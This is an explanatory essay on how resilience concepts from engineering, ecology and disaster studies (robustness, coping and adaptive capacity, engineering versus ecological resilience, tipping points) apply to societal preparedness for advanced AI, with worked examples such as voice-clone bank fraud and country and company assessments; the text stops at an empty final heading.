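# Resilience concepts from ecology, engineering and disaster studies applied to AI

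## The basic terms and how they reached AI policy

Resilience is the general word for a system's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Engineers apply it to beams and machines, ecologists to lakes and forests, and disaster planners to towns and countries. In the 2020s researchers and officials began to apply it to societies in which many people, some of them hostile or careless, can use powerful artificial intelligence. By then the word had several meanings, and writers on AI have used more than one of them.

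### Beams, fish and floods

"Resilience" comes from the Latin *resilire*, to leap or rebound. Alexander (2013), in *Resilience and disaster risk reduction*, traces its first serious use in mechanics to 1858, when the Scottish engineer William Rankine applied it to steel beams. A resilient beam resists a load through its strength and absorbs the rest through ductility, deforming instead of snapping. Materials scientists now also use the word in a narrower sense, the modulus of resilience, which is the energy that a cubic metre of material can absorb and release before it bends permanently. For a material that stretches in proportion to the load, it equals σ²/2E, where σ is the stress at which permanent bending begins and E is the stiffness. A common structural steel, with σ at 250 megapascals and E at 200 gigapascals, stores about 156 kilojoules per cubic metre. Past that point the beam may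 still carry its load, but it will not return to its original shape. Even for a steel beam, then, "resilience" can mean either returning to shape or continuing to carry a load while bent.

Reliability engineers work with machines whose task and operating conditions are specified in advance. They aim for robustness, the ability to keep performing a stated function under a stated range of disturbances without having to change.

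The ecologist C. S. Holling thought this a poor model for living systems. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, Holling (1973) contrasted engineered devices, which face a narrow and predictable range of conditions, with ecosystems, which keep meeting unexpected ones. He argued that for an ecosystem, steady performance matters less than persistence. Some of his evidence came from the Great Lakes, where fishing fleets took large harvests of sturgeon, herring and whitefish for a long time before the populations suddenly collapsed. The good catches had not shown how close the collapse was, and when fishing later eased, none of the populations showed any sign of returning to its old level. Holling therefore distinguished how quickly a system returns to normal from how much disturbance it can absorb before it becomes a different kind of system. These two properties are now called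 engineering resilience and ecological resilience.

He also advised managers to admit their ignorance, keep options open, and build systems that can absorb future events "in whatever unexpected form they may take". In *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research*, Lindseth traces how the idea spread from ecology to the protection of critical infrastructure through Amory and L. Hunter Lovins, whose book *Brittle Power* called for a "design science of resilience" and credited Holling.

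The same storm can kill thousands in one place and almost nobody in another, so disaster researchers studied the conditions in the places that storms hit. In 1979 UNDRO, then the United Nations' disaster relief office, convened an international expert group to review its work on vulnerability analysis. Graveline and Germain (2022), in *Disaster Risk Resilience*, date the first uses of the word "resilience" in disaster management to the 1970s, but say it became truly important only from the end of the century onward.

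The standard definitions date from 2 February 2017, when the UN General Assembly (2017) endorsed a common terminology for reducing disaster risk. The United Nations terms that matter most here are these:

- A hazard is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage, disruption or environmental harm.
- Exposure is the situation of people, housing, infrastructure and other "tangible human assets located in hazard-prone areas".
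- Vulnerability is the set of physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make people or assets more susceptible to a hazard's impacts.
- Capacity is the combination of strengths and resources available to manage and reduce the risk. Coping capacity, a part of it, is the ability to manage adverse conditions with the skills and resources at hand.

Disaster risk is the potential loss over a given period, "determined probabilistically as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity", or R = f(H, E, V, C). The definition does not specify the form of the function, and the simplest choice is to multiply.

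Suppose a river has a one in a hundred chance each year of flooding a valley floor (the hazard) where a town has 2,000 houses (the exposure). A flood does $60,000 of damage to each unprepared house (the vulnerability), but warnings, pumps and helpful neighbours prevent a fifth of that (the capacity). The expected loss per year is 0.01 × 2,000 × $60,000 × 0.8, or $960,000. If 500 households move uphill, it falls to $720,000. If instead everyone raises their boilers and wiring, halving the damage, it falls to $480,000. Both changes reduce the loss even though the river is just as likely to flood, which is what people in the field mean when they insist that disasters "result from human choices", as PreventionWeb's *Disasters from A to Z* puts it.

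The original town's losses average $960,000 a year, but it loses nothing for decades and then $96 million in a week. The formula doesn't measure whether the town can recover from that.

### Five words for one flood

Suppose the town builds a levee four metres high. In any flood below that height, the streets stay dry without anyone having to act. This is robustness, and it does not extend to floods higher than the levee.

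One spring the water reaches four and a half metres, and the town depends on its coping capacity: the boats, the shelter in the school, the families' savings, and the nurse who knows which of her patients cannot climb stairs. These limit the damage while the water is high and help people through the following weeks, but they don't make the next flood milder.

Adaptive capacity is the ability to learn and to change rules, practices or structures so that later shocks do less harm. The town shows it if the council works out why the warning came late, rewrites the building code and gets people to obey it. A town can cope well but adapt badly, for example if it skillfully rescues everyone every ten years but rebuilds the same cellars each time.

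Finally, the townspeople may conclude that they should not live on the valley floor, let the river flood it, and rebuild on the hill with a different layout and perhaps a different economy. This is transformation, a change to a fundamentally different system when people cannot or should not keep the existing one.

Resilience in the general sense covers all of this. UNDRR's *Resilience* (2017), a page from the UN disaster risk office, defines it to include the ability "to resist, absorb, accommodate, adapt to, transform and recover from" a hazard's effects in good time, partly by preserving and restoring essential structures and functions. An earlier UN definition from 2009, which Alexander quotes, had neither "adapt to" nor "transform". Alexander warned that even the meanings in that shorter version could contradict each other, since restoring an equilibrium is the opposite of leaving it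 for a new state. The 2017 wording has made the problem worse. A council that must choose between rebuilding the valley floor and abandoning it can call either one resilience, which is partly why people complain that the word is a buzzword. The narrower terms are more useful because a council that uses them has to make its choice explicit.

### Why diffusion turned attention to society

With AI, a few companies can shape the hazard itself, at least at first, whereas the town cannot change the river. A company can leave a dangerous ability out of a model, train the model to refuse certain requests, or keep the model on its own servers behind a filter. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls such steps capability-modifying interventions, and gives an early and unusually clear explanation of why they become less effective over time.

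Diffusion is the spread of an AI capability to many users, beyond the control of its first developers. Falling costs drive much of it. The computing needed to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million, and two years later the company Mosaic advertised the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. A rule for every model above a fixed level of ability would therefore apply to smaller and smaller developers, and someday perhaps to private citizens. Bernardi and colleagues consider this both impractical and undesirable.

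Capabilities also spread in other ways. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who downloads them can run the model privately and often remove its safeguards at little cost. Other developers lose control of their weights by accident. Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after Meta had offered it to researchers on request. Even when restrictions work, they also affect legitimate users, since a filter that keeps virology from a terrorist keeps it from medical students too.

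*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports estimates that open-weight models trail the most advanced models by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. On those figures, a company that withholds a dangerous capability from the public gives everyone else at most a year to prepare before open-weight models have it.

Bernardi and colleagues conclude that society needs adaptation as well, which they define as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread. They describe harm as a chain running from development through diffusion and use to an initial harm and then its wider impact. Adaptation acts on the links after diffusion. In their example, a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails to a company's staff to steal secrets. The company can make the attempt harder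 by making staff contact details hard to find (avoidance). It can train staff and restrict access to sensitive files so that the attempt fails (defence). It can also keep some false documents on its servers so that a successful theft is worth less (remedy).

They do not propose to drop restriction. Rules aimed at the most advanced models of the day, instead of at a fixed level of ability, may stay workable for longer, and adaptation is meant as a complement to them. The comparison they draw is with climate policy, where governments both cut emissions and prepare for the warming that happens anyway, and where adaptation takes 27% of the money by one OECD estimate. (Readers who move between these fields should watch the word "mitigation". In climate policy it means cutting emissions at the source, while in the UN disaster vocabulary it means lessening a hazardous event's impact, which is close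 to what climate writers call adaptation.)

Avoidance, defence and remedy correspond only roughly to the terms used for the flood town. Defence and remedy act on vulnerability and capacity, as raised boilers and pumps do. But avoidance includes the threat of prison, which changes how often attacks occur. In the flood formula, frequency is part of the hazard, and floods cannot be deterred. The UN definition of hazard includes human activity, but its notes exclude armed conflict, so some deliberate attacks fall outside it. Exposure is also hard to apply because, unlike houses on a flood plain, some of what AI may damage, such as public trust in an election result, is intangible and cannot be mapped.

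### From one paper to a policy pillar

Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to adapt, that is, its ability to keep finding risks, choosing responses and checking whether the responses work. They note that the word has other standard meanings. Theirs is close to adaptive capacity and mostly leaves out robustness.

AI policy adopted the broader meaning of resilience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, has a section on societal resilience. It defines the term as the ability of a society's systems to "resist, absorb, recover from, and adapt to" shocks and harms. The cyberattack examples show these four functions most clearly. Multi-factor login helps resist attacks by keeping some attackers out. Dividing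 a network into sealed segments helps absorb them, because a hospital can keep running while one part is infected. Offline backups let the hospital recover without paying a ransom, and incident reporting helps others adapt.

The same report's glossary defines resilience without the word "resist". The omission looks accidental, but it changes what counts as resilience. One of the report's examples is screening DNA orders so that nobody can buy the materials for a dangerous pathogen by post. This is resilience under the definition that includes "resist", but prevention under the glossary's. The glossary also defines "vulnerability" differently from the UN. It uses the usual computer security sense of a flaw that a malicious actor could exploit, so poverty or old age would not qualify.

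Bengio and colleagues find current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Incident response for cyberattacks is fairly mature, but automatic detection of AI-generated content is not, and there is little concrete evidence of how well most measures work against AI in particular. Their table of examples draws on precedents from risks that did not involve AI. The case for these measures therefore rests largely on analogy, which can fail where AI differs from the older dangers.

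Resilience is also hard to fund because everyone shares its benefits, so no single firm has much reason to pay for it. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million Societal Resilience Fund, and the UK AI Security Institute offered grants totalling up to £4 million. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion, but technical work on AI resilience is only one of the causes that money is meant to support. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024.

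By July 2026 resilience had moved up the research agenda. The Singapore Consensus, the outcome of a meeting that May with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sets out what AI safety researchers should work on. Its 2025 edition had three main areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. Research on societal resilience was part of the third, according to *Strengthening global AI safety*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy site. Casper and Mindermann made it a fourth pillar, arguing that growing numbers of misuse incidents and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. The new pillar covers little that engineers of Rankine's day would have called resilience. It includes incident response, preparation for biological and cyber threats, and public AI literacy, but also the tracking of models and computing hardware, and identity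 systems for AI agents, which are programs that act on their own.

The agreement between these documents is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the same people worked on them. Bernardi informally reviewed the *International AI Safety Report*, Casper belonged to its writing group, and Bengio sat on the Singapore steering committee. Listing a measure as a research priority also doesn't show that it works. Research may not remove one difficulty that Casper and Mindermann identify: building resilience benefits from repeated trials, and AI may allow few of them.

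The vocabulary of resilience suits floods partly because floods recur. A levee helps if someone can predict how high the water is likely to rise, and if the threat isn't deliberately planned around the levee. Shelters and savings help if the water eventually recedes. Learning from a flood requires enough time before the next one, and moving uphill requires higher ground to move to. Applying each concept to AI therefore requires identifying what it assumes about a shock and the system it strikes, and checking whether those assumptions still hold when the shock comes from AI.

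## Resilience of what, to what and for whom

Calling something resilient means little without saying what is resilient and to what. Managers of lakes and pastures kept asking the ecologists Carpenter, Walker and colleagues how to tell whether resilience was rising or falling. In *From Metaphor to Measurement* (2001), the ecologists concluded that resilience cannot be measured without first choosing which state of the system matters and which disturbances it has to survive.

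One of the cases Carpenter and colleagues examined was the dry rangeland of western New South Wales, where pastoralists raised sheep for wool. Heavy grazing left too little grass to carry the fires that had kept shrubs in check, so shrubs took over large areas. When wool prices then fell, many pastoralists had to leave the land. Others switched to goats, which eat shrubs and had become worth more than sheep. Wool production had not been resilient, but Carpenter and colleagues judged that livestock farming as a whole probably was. Whether the region counts as resilient therefore depends on which of the two is being assessed.

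Resilience is not always desirable. Carpenter and colleagues point out that dictatorships and polluted water supplies can be highly resilient. A gang of fraudsters can be too, if it keeps working after the police arrest its leader.

### Whose resilience, when and where

Social scientists added the third question, "for whom?" The geographer Susan Cutter observed in *Resilience to What?* (2016) that how researchers and officials define resilience and vulnerability influences what they measure and how they make decisions. Meerow and Newell proposed in *Urban resilience for whom, what, when, where, and why?* (2016) that city planners settle all five questions openly, because each answer produces winners and losers.

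Meerow and Newell compared two hypothetical plans for new parks and rain gardens in Los Angeles. One plan put them where flood maps showed the most danger, and the other put them where residents had the least park space within reach. Neighbourhoods that ranked high on the first plan tended to rank low on the second. But the trade-offs a planner could see depended on the size of the areas on the map. When Meerow and Newell repeated the comparison with the city's much larger council districts, the conflict became too weak to be statistically significant, and some of the neighbourhoods with the greatest need were hidden by their district's average.

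Averages can also improve because people leave. In *Victims of resilience*, Roper and Casagrande tested how well a widely used index of social vulnerability predicted which parts of New Orleans regained their population after Hurricane Katrina. In a 2025 note about the study, Casagrande recalled a mayor who had boasted of making his town more resilient by using federal buyouts to get rid of poor people. In a town where 600 households earn $80,000 a year and 400 earn $20,000, the average is $56,000. If a flood drives out half of the poorer households for good, the average rises to $65,000, although nobody earns more. An official who tracks average income will record a strong recovery because the 200 households that lost their homes are no longer in the data.

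Resilience in one period or place can also reduce resilience later or across a larger area. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that iron axes probably helped early farming societies to persist by letting farmers clear more forest and grow more food. Once they had cleared too much, leaving fields fallow no longer restored the soil, and their successors were worse off. Similarly, a region may survive a drought because the state sends supplies, but if many regions rely on the same help, the state itself may become less resilient.

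### Specified and general resilience

Specified resilience is the resilience of a named system to a named disturbance. General resilience is the capacity to deal with many kinds of disturbance, including unforeseen ones. A society needs some of each, but increasing specified resilience can reduce general resilience.

Meerow and Newell report the argument that a grid run entirely on wind might suit today's energy and climate concerns, while a more varied supply would leave more room to adjust to later changes. Suppose two towns each need 100 megawatts and cannot store power or buy it from elsewhere. The first relies entirely on wind; the second gets 50 megawatts from wind, 25 from gas and 25 from a dam. If gas imports stop, the first town loses nothing and the second loses a quarter of its supply. In a windless week, the first loses everything and the second loses half. Planners who considered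 only the risk to gas imports would choose the first town's system.

Money spent on one defence is also not available for others, and some defences directly obstruct the response to a different shock. Barriers around an important building help protect it from attack, but may slow relief workers after an earthquake. In New South Wales, the state leased land almost entirely for grazing. Carpenter and colleagues credit these leases with preventing soil degradation, but the leases also made it hard for families to turn to crops or charcoal when wool failed.

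### A cloned voice on the telephone

AI-assisted fraud raises all of these questions. Suppose a criminal copies a young man's voice from an online video, phones his grandmother and uses the voice to beg for bail money. She logs in to her bank and sends $10,000. The bank's identity checks have worked, because the customer herself ordered the payment.

Suppose this happens in one year to 200 of the bank's 100,000 elderly customers, with a total loss of $2 million. If the law leaves the loss with whoever authorised the payment, the bank loses nothing directly, and its balance sheet is resilient to voice cloning even if the number of victims rises tenfold. The payment system has also worked as intended, since it moved the money quickly to the account the customer named. But the victims' savings are not resilient. The loss averages only $20 per elderly customer, but it falls entirely on 200 people.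 A woman of eighty who loses $10,000 of her $12,000 savings has little time to earn it back.

Now let the bank hold every transfer above $1,000 to a new recipient for a day, which gives the grandmother time to ring her grandson. Assume that this stops 60% of the frauds and also delays 500,000 honest payments a year. The outcome depends on whether the bank must refund victims:

| Policy | Bank's yearly loss | Customers' yearly loss | Honest payments delayed |
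|---|---|---|---|
| No refund, no hold | $0 | $2 million | 0 |
| Refund, no hold | $2 million | $0 | 0 |
| No refund, one-day hold | $0 | $0.8 million | 500,000 |
| Refund and one-day hold | $0.8 million | $0 | 500,000 |

The hold saves $1.2 million for whoever bears the losses, either the customers or a bank that must refund them. A bank that pays no refunds therefore has little financial reason to impose a hold. Refunds protect the victims' savings but don't stop the fraud, so the criminals still collect their $2 million.

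The hold delays about 4,200 honest payments for each fraud it stops. Most of those customers will hardly notice. But the grandmother may need to pay an unfamiliar plumber in January, and a family fleeing a flood may need to pay a new landlord the same afternoon. The bank could waive the hold in emergencies, but the criminal also pretends to be calling about an emergency, so the waiver could let the fraud through.

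A stricter rule that held every transfer would do more damage, because businesses often pay their bills with money that has just come in. Five payments in a row, each funded by the one before, can clear in an afternoon when transfers are instant, but would take five days if each were held for a day. The rule would make customers' savings safer from impersonators but make the payment system worse at its main task. It also might not help other banks' customers, since the criminals might start calling them instead.

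### Assessing a country

In the 2024 Rachel Carson Lecture, Cutter argued that "what you can measure is what gets managed". AI researchers have begun to choose what to measure. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) treat a country as the system and treat cyber, chemical and biological attacks that misuse advanced AI as the shock.

Their method has two steps. They first define three concepts, vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity, and then look for measurable indicators to stand in for each. For biological attacks, hospital beds per person indicate vulnerability, stockpiles of medicines indicate coping capacity, and screening of DNA orders indicates adaptive capacity. (They use "adaptive capacity" broadly, so that it includes preventive measures already in force as well as the ability to change.)

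Gandhi and colleagues applied the framework to Australia using public data. The country had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Australia did not require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, put Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, yet only 15% of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. They concluded that Australia might improve its medical stockpiles, its screening and training for chemical and biological threats, its government cybersecurity and its cyber workforce.

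They did not give Australia an overall score. They had neither defined an ideal level of resilience nor collected comparable data from other countries, so they could not tell whether its performance was good enough. Some of the indicators are also loose, such as the number of software developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, which stands in for the number of cybersecurity professionals. They left out loss of control over AI because they thought its definitions were too undeveloped for this kind of assessment.

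Treating a whole country as the unit also leaves "for whom" largely unanswered. A national count of hospital beds cannot show whether a remote town has any. Gandhi and colleagues recognise that deciding which risks matter involves value judgements, and they want affected communities to take part. The Australian trial was a desk exercise and did not include them.

### Assessing a company

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) uses the framework to assess how a company that deploys AI agents adds to or reduces a society's ability to withstand AI, rather than to assess that ability itself. A company's own resilience is a poor guide to this because it can conflict with society's. The paper gives the example of a tobacco company that thrives in a recession.

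Simons and colleagues drew up 16 indicators, mostly from practices that the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, recommends for managing the risks of AI agents. They then searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords and sorted 142 relevant excerpts under the indicators. Microsoft's coverage was strongest where resilience overlaps with products it sells, such as security software and tools that give each agent a verifiable identity. It was weaker where a commitment might cost the company money or limit its freedom. The researchers found no promise of an emergency shutdown, although Microsoft does describe software that blocks risky actions by agents. "Remediation" usually meant fixing a security problem, not compensating people harmed by an agent. In the fraud example, it would mean closing the security gap but not refunding the grandmother.

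Simons and colleagues chose Microsoft partly because it publishes so much about its AI governance, which makes gaps in its documents more informative than gaps in those of a company that publishes less. Still, Microsoft may do things it doesn't publish, or fail to do things it promises. The indicators also need testing. Simons and colleagues leave it to later work to check whether other readers would code the same excerpts in the same way, and whether companies that cover more indicators have fewer or milder incidents.

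### What companies tell their shareholders

*The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) covered far more companies in less depth. It used a language model to classify passages about AI in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK listed companies, published between 2020 and early 2026. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. But the model rated only 4.3% of the 2025 reports as substantive on AI risk, a rating that required a specific mechanism along with concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. A report would have qualified if it said the company had set aside £5 million to bring three AI systems into line with EU law by a given date, but not if it only warned that AI regulation "may affect our compliance obligations".

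The share of reports with at least one concrete risk passage may be higher than 4.3%, because each report received the most common rating among its risk passages. A report with one concrete passage and three vague ones did not count as substantive. The rise in mentions is better supported. Jaworski and Sutton checked the model's work against 474 passages labelled by a person and found that it had identified 97% of the genuine risk passages, and that 82% of the passages it marked as risks were correct. The check used only large companies' filings from 2023 and 2024, so it is weaker support for the figures on smaller companies.

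On AIM, London's lightly regulated market for smaller companies, 6.4% of the 2025 reports mentioned AI risk, compared with 57.8% on the Main Market. Among energy companies the figure was 20%. Only four reports in the whole collection described harm that AI had caused, which probably reflects where companies report incidents more than how many occur.

Jaworski and Sutton warn that disclosure is not the same as exposure. A company may write about AI because investors expect it to, or keep quiet about a serious weakness for fear of liability. Companies write annual reports for shareholders and regulators, so the reports mainly concern the company's own resilience. Many of the 2025 reports mention fraud that AI makes faster, but a bank whose customers bear the losses could truthfully tell its shareholders that fraud using cloned voices was not a major risk to the business.

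### Shocks that nobody named

Meerow and Newell cite Wu and Wu, who object to naming threats and prefer general resilience, because a focus on specific threats tends to reduce the flexibility and variety of possible responses. A bank that prepared only for stolen passwords would be unprepared for the grandmother's call, since she used her own password. AI makes this worry more pressing because new capabilities can create kinds of attack that nobody has listed.

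Resilience is hard to discuss without naming a threat. Simons and colleagues recommend it partly because it does not depend on listing every failure in advance, but they also write that resilience is always resilience to a given threat. Their indicators apply only to the risks of AI agents.

The objection shows that any list of threats will be incomplete, but it gives planners no reason to leave the system or the beneficiaries unnamed. A city can require that pensioners be able to buy food if electronic payments stop for three days, whatever the cause. It can test this by switching off the payments in one district for an afternoon and seeing who cannot buy food. A claim to be ready for anything is much harder to check. In *A quantitative framework for assessing ecological resilience*, Baho, Allen and colleagues suggest approaching general resilience by measuring several attributes of an ecosystem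 at once, including its thresholds and its adaptive capacity, though societies would need their own measures.

Carpenter and colleagues insisted on naming the disturbance, but they also expected surprises. They advised monitoring programmes to spend part of their money on indicators that seem relevant now and the rest on looking for new ones, because old indicators can become misleading as a system changes. A bank could follow this advice by counting cloned-voice frauds and paying someone to read complaints that fit no existing category.

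## Engineering resilience and ecological resilience

A planner who has named the system, the shock and the people to protect must still choose which of two properties to measure. Holling distinguished them in 1973, then named them and set out what each assumes in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996). Engineering resilience concerns stability near a single steady state, measured by resistance to disturbance and speed of return. Ecological resilience is the size of the disturbance that a system can absorb before its structure changes, and by structure Holling meant the variables and processes that control the system's behaviour.

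### The ball and the valley

Holling explained the difference with drawings of a ball on a landscape. The ball's position stands for the current state of the system, and the slopes stand for the forces acting on it. The first landscape has a single valley, so the ball rolls back to the bottom however hard someone pushes it. A steeper valley only makes the ball harder to move and quicker to return.

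The second landscape has two valleys with a ridge between them. After a gentle push, the ball still rolls back to where it started, but a push over the ridge sends it to the bottom of the other valley, where it stays. Each valley represents a stability domain, the set of conditions from which a system returns to the same lasting state, and crossing the ridge represents a regime shift.

This second landscape also changes over time. Holling drew it at four moments. At each successive one, a smaller push is enough to move the ball across, until it rolls over without any push, though it may hardly have moved before then. *Critical transitions in the Amazon forest system*, a review, describes the same pattern in ecosystems, which often lose resilience while staying close to their usual state.

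The right measure therefore depends on how many stable states the system has. Holling wrote that if a system has only one, measures such as return time are the only ones possible. If it has two, a manager who measures only return time may not notice that smaller and smaller disturbances could push the system from one state into the other.

### Adding up lost service

Engineers who study disasters have a standard way to put a number on the first kind of resilience. Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed it in 2003 for communities hit by earthquakes. Let Q(t) be the quality of a service at time t, as a percentage of normal. The loss of resilience is the area between normal service and actual service, from the shock at t₀ to full recovery at t₁:

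loss = ∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt

Suppose a benefits office normally processes 1,000 claims a day. A computer failure cuts its output by 60 percentage points, to 400 claims a day, and output then returns to normal in a straight line over five days. The lost output is the area of a triangle, ½ × 60 × 5, or 150 point-days. Each point is ten claims a day, so the office has processed 1,500 fewer claims than usual.

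The measure combines resistance (the height of the triangle) with speed of return (its base), which makes it convenient for comparing investments. But different disruptions can have the same score. A drop of 30 points that takes ten days to repair also comes to 150 point-days, although claimants might much prefer one disruption to the other. Delays for claimants also continue after the office's output recovers. If 1,000 new claims arrive each day and the office can handle at most 1,050, it needs another 30 days to clear the backlog.

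A more basic limitation is that the calculation assumes output will return to its normal level. If the office settles permanently at 95% of its old output, the loss grows by five point-days every day, and an analyst has to pick an arbitrary date to stop counting.

### Fast recovery with a thin margin

A short equation shows how far the two kinds of resilience can diverge. Let x be the share of a pasture covered in grass, measured so that 1 is full cover and 0 means shrubs have taken over:

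dx/dt = r x (1 − x)(x − a)

The left side is the rate at which grass cover changes. On the right, r sets the overall speed, and a, which lies between 0 and 1, is the tipping level. When x is above a, all the factors on the right are positive and the grass spreads towards full cover. When x is below a, the last factor is negative and the grass shrinks towards nothing. The pasture has two stable states, at 0 and 1, separated by the tipping level a. *Ecological complexity and the biosphere* uses one-variable equations of this general kind, with a random term added for continual small shocks, as the simplest description of an ecosystem with alternative states.

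Near full cover, x is almost 1 and x − a is almost 1 − a, so a small gap 1 − x closes at the rate r(1 − a), which is the engineering resilience. The ecological resilience is 1 − a, the distance from full cover to the ridge. The pasture survives any sudden loss of grass smaller than this. If a drought cuts the grass to x₀, and x₀ is above a, the equation also gives the area of lost cover as (1/ra) × ln[x₀(1 − a)/(x₀ − a)].

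Now compare two invented pastures, with time in years:

| | Fast pasture (r = 10, a = 0.8) | Slow pasture (r = 1, a = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Return rate near full cover | 2 per year | 0.8 per year |
| Time to halve a small gap | about 4 months | about 10 months |
| Limit on a survivable loss | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Lost cover after a drop of 0.1 | 7 point-years | 14 point-years |
| Lost cover after a drop of 0.3 | never recovers | 57 point-years |

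The first drought to kill 30% of the grass would destroy the fast pasture, while the slow pasture would recover. But a rancher who had seen only mild droughts would have good evidence that the fast pasture was more resilient.

Recovering quickly can still help a system survive, because it restores the margin before the next shock. Two droughts that each remove 15% of the cover will push the fast pasture over the ridge if they come together, but not if they come several years apart and the grass grows back in between.

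The two measures, return rate and margin, fall together if a rises while r stays the same. This is why ecologists look for slowing recovery when they try to detect an approaching shift. But a manager may be raising r at the same time, for example with fertiliser. If r rises from 1 to 10 while a rises from 0.2 to 0.8, recovery from small droughts becomes more than twice as fast even though the margin falls by three quarters.

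### Control that bred fragility

Holling thought something like this had happened in many managed ecosystems. On the grasslands of eastern and southern Africa, herds of wild grazers used to arrive in bursts, eat heavily and move on. Some grasses had deep roots and withstood both grazing and drought, while others grew faster and tasted better but died in droughts. The bursts of grazing held back the fast-growing grasses often enough for both kinds to survive. When ranchers replaced the herds with cattle at a steady, moderate density, the fast-growing grasses took over everywhere. The land produced more for a while, but woody shrubs could then take over after a drought that the old mixture would have survived.

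In the 1950s and 1960s, foresters in eastern Canada sprayed insecticide against the spruce budworm, a moth whose caterpillars strip conifers of their needles. The spraying kept trees alive and protected the pulp and paper industry, so companies built more mills. It also left large areas of ageing forest moderately but persistently infested and exposed to a worse outbreak than any before. Salmon hatcheries on the west coast of North America had similar effects. They made catches larger and more predictable, which drew in more boats, and the extra fishing wiped out many of the weaker wild stocks. The industry came to depend on a few hatchery stocks just as changes in the ocean began to reduce them.

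"Short-term success in stabilizing production leads to long-term surprise," Holling wrote. Agencies also grew narrower in their attention, industries became more dependent, and the public lost trust. In New Brunswick, oil prices were making spraying more expensive and the stock of harvestable trees was falling, while staff believed they had the budworm under control at a reasonable cost. A forest inventory in the late 1970s showed that there would not be enough wood for the existing mills, as computer models had already predicted. The crisis led to a new law on forest licences and more flexible regional management, so this kind of fragility need not end in permanent ruin.

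Holling knew these cases well, but they are not a representative sample and cannot show how often tight control ends badly. He looked for a counterexample and found one in warm-blooded animals, whose tight control of body temperature should make them fail by the logic of the budworm forest. Birds and mammals keep their temperature within a narrow range, dangerously close to the level that would kill them, and use about ten times as much energy for metabolism as cold-blooded animals do.

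Holling collected data on the range of internal temperatures that different animals can survive. The range was about 40 degrees Celsius for cold-blooded land animals, whose temperature varies most, 30 for cold-blooded water animals, and 20 for warm-blooded animals. He concluded that reducing variability "inevitably" reduces resilience in the part of the system under control. Three broad groups that differ in many other ways are weak evidence for "inevitably", but the pattern fits his cases.

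Holling gives two reasons why mammals flourish despite tightly controlling their body temperature. First, five overlapping mechanisms, including evaporative cooling and heat production, keep the temperature steady and respond continually to small changes, whereas the forestry agencies had gradually cut themselves off from the forest they were regulating. Second, mammals tolerate less internal variation in exchange for tolerating more external variation. A change of a few degrees in its blood may kill a mammal, but it can hunt on a frosty night when a lizard can barely move. On this account, tight control is dangerous mainly when the controllers stop noticing the harm it does and gain no new freedom to act.

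### Do real ecosystems have thresholds?

Holling's argument for measuring ecological resilience depends on a system having more than one stability domain, and ecologists have long disputed how common such systems are. In *Reconciling Resilience*, Allen, Chaffin and Garmestani recall that Holling's 1973 paper was first ignored and then met with scepticism, largely because few ecologists had records long enough to reveal a regime shift. They believe later data settled the matter in Holling's favour. They also argue that ecological resilience includes bouncing back as a special case, since a system that stays within its stability domain returns after a disturbance.

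The early evidence for alternative states was weak. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science to effectively influence policy* quotes the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues admitting that critics had strongly attacked the first experimental examples, and that alternative states seemed easier to demonstrate in models than in nature. The article also lists better examples that followed, including shallow lakes that switch between clear and murky water, coral reefs, and a whole-lake experiment.

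In 2020 the marine ecologist Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues looked for thresholds across ecology by combining 36 meta-analyses, which contained 4,601 measurements of how ecosystems respond to pressures such as warming, fertiliser and fishing. In 23 of the 36, the response changed as the pressure increased. A threshold should also make responses start to vary more widely at the pressure where some systems have tipped and others have not, and split them into two clusters, one for each state. The spread of responses changed significantly in only eight of the meta-analyses, and the change looked like a threshold in only three of those. None of the 36 showed two clusters.

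When Hillebrand and colleagues ran their tests on simulated data with built-in thresholds, moderate random variation was enough to hide them. They did not conclude that thresholds don't exist, but argued that a policy of keeping pressure safely below a threshold has no firm basis if nobody can find it. In a 2020 idw press release about the work, *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?*, Hillebrand added that people who wait for a clear tipping point may overlook small changes that add up, until they forget what a healthy ecosystem looked like.

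Other ecologists replied in 2021 that pooling many places is a poor way to look for thresholds. If ten lakes turn murky at ten different levels of pollution, the share of clear lakes falls by a tenth at a time as pollution rises, and the average looks gradual even though every lake has flipped. The clusters of clear and murky lakes would still be visible in clean data, but not if the lakes also differed in how much they changed and the measurements were noisy. The ecologists also defended acting on a threshold whose position is unknown. In behavioural experiments, people harvesting a shared resource avoided crossing a threshold once they knew one existed.

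The two sides agree on more than their exchange suggests. Some lakes do have alternative states, and pooled data rarely show where a threshold lies. Complexity and pressure are therefore not enough to show that a system has an alternative state. A claim that AI will push a society past a tipping point needs evidence about that society, including a mechanism that would keep it from returning to its earlier state.

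### Which AI shocks have a way back

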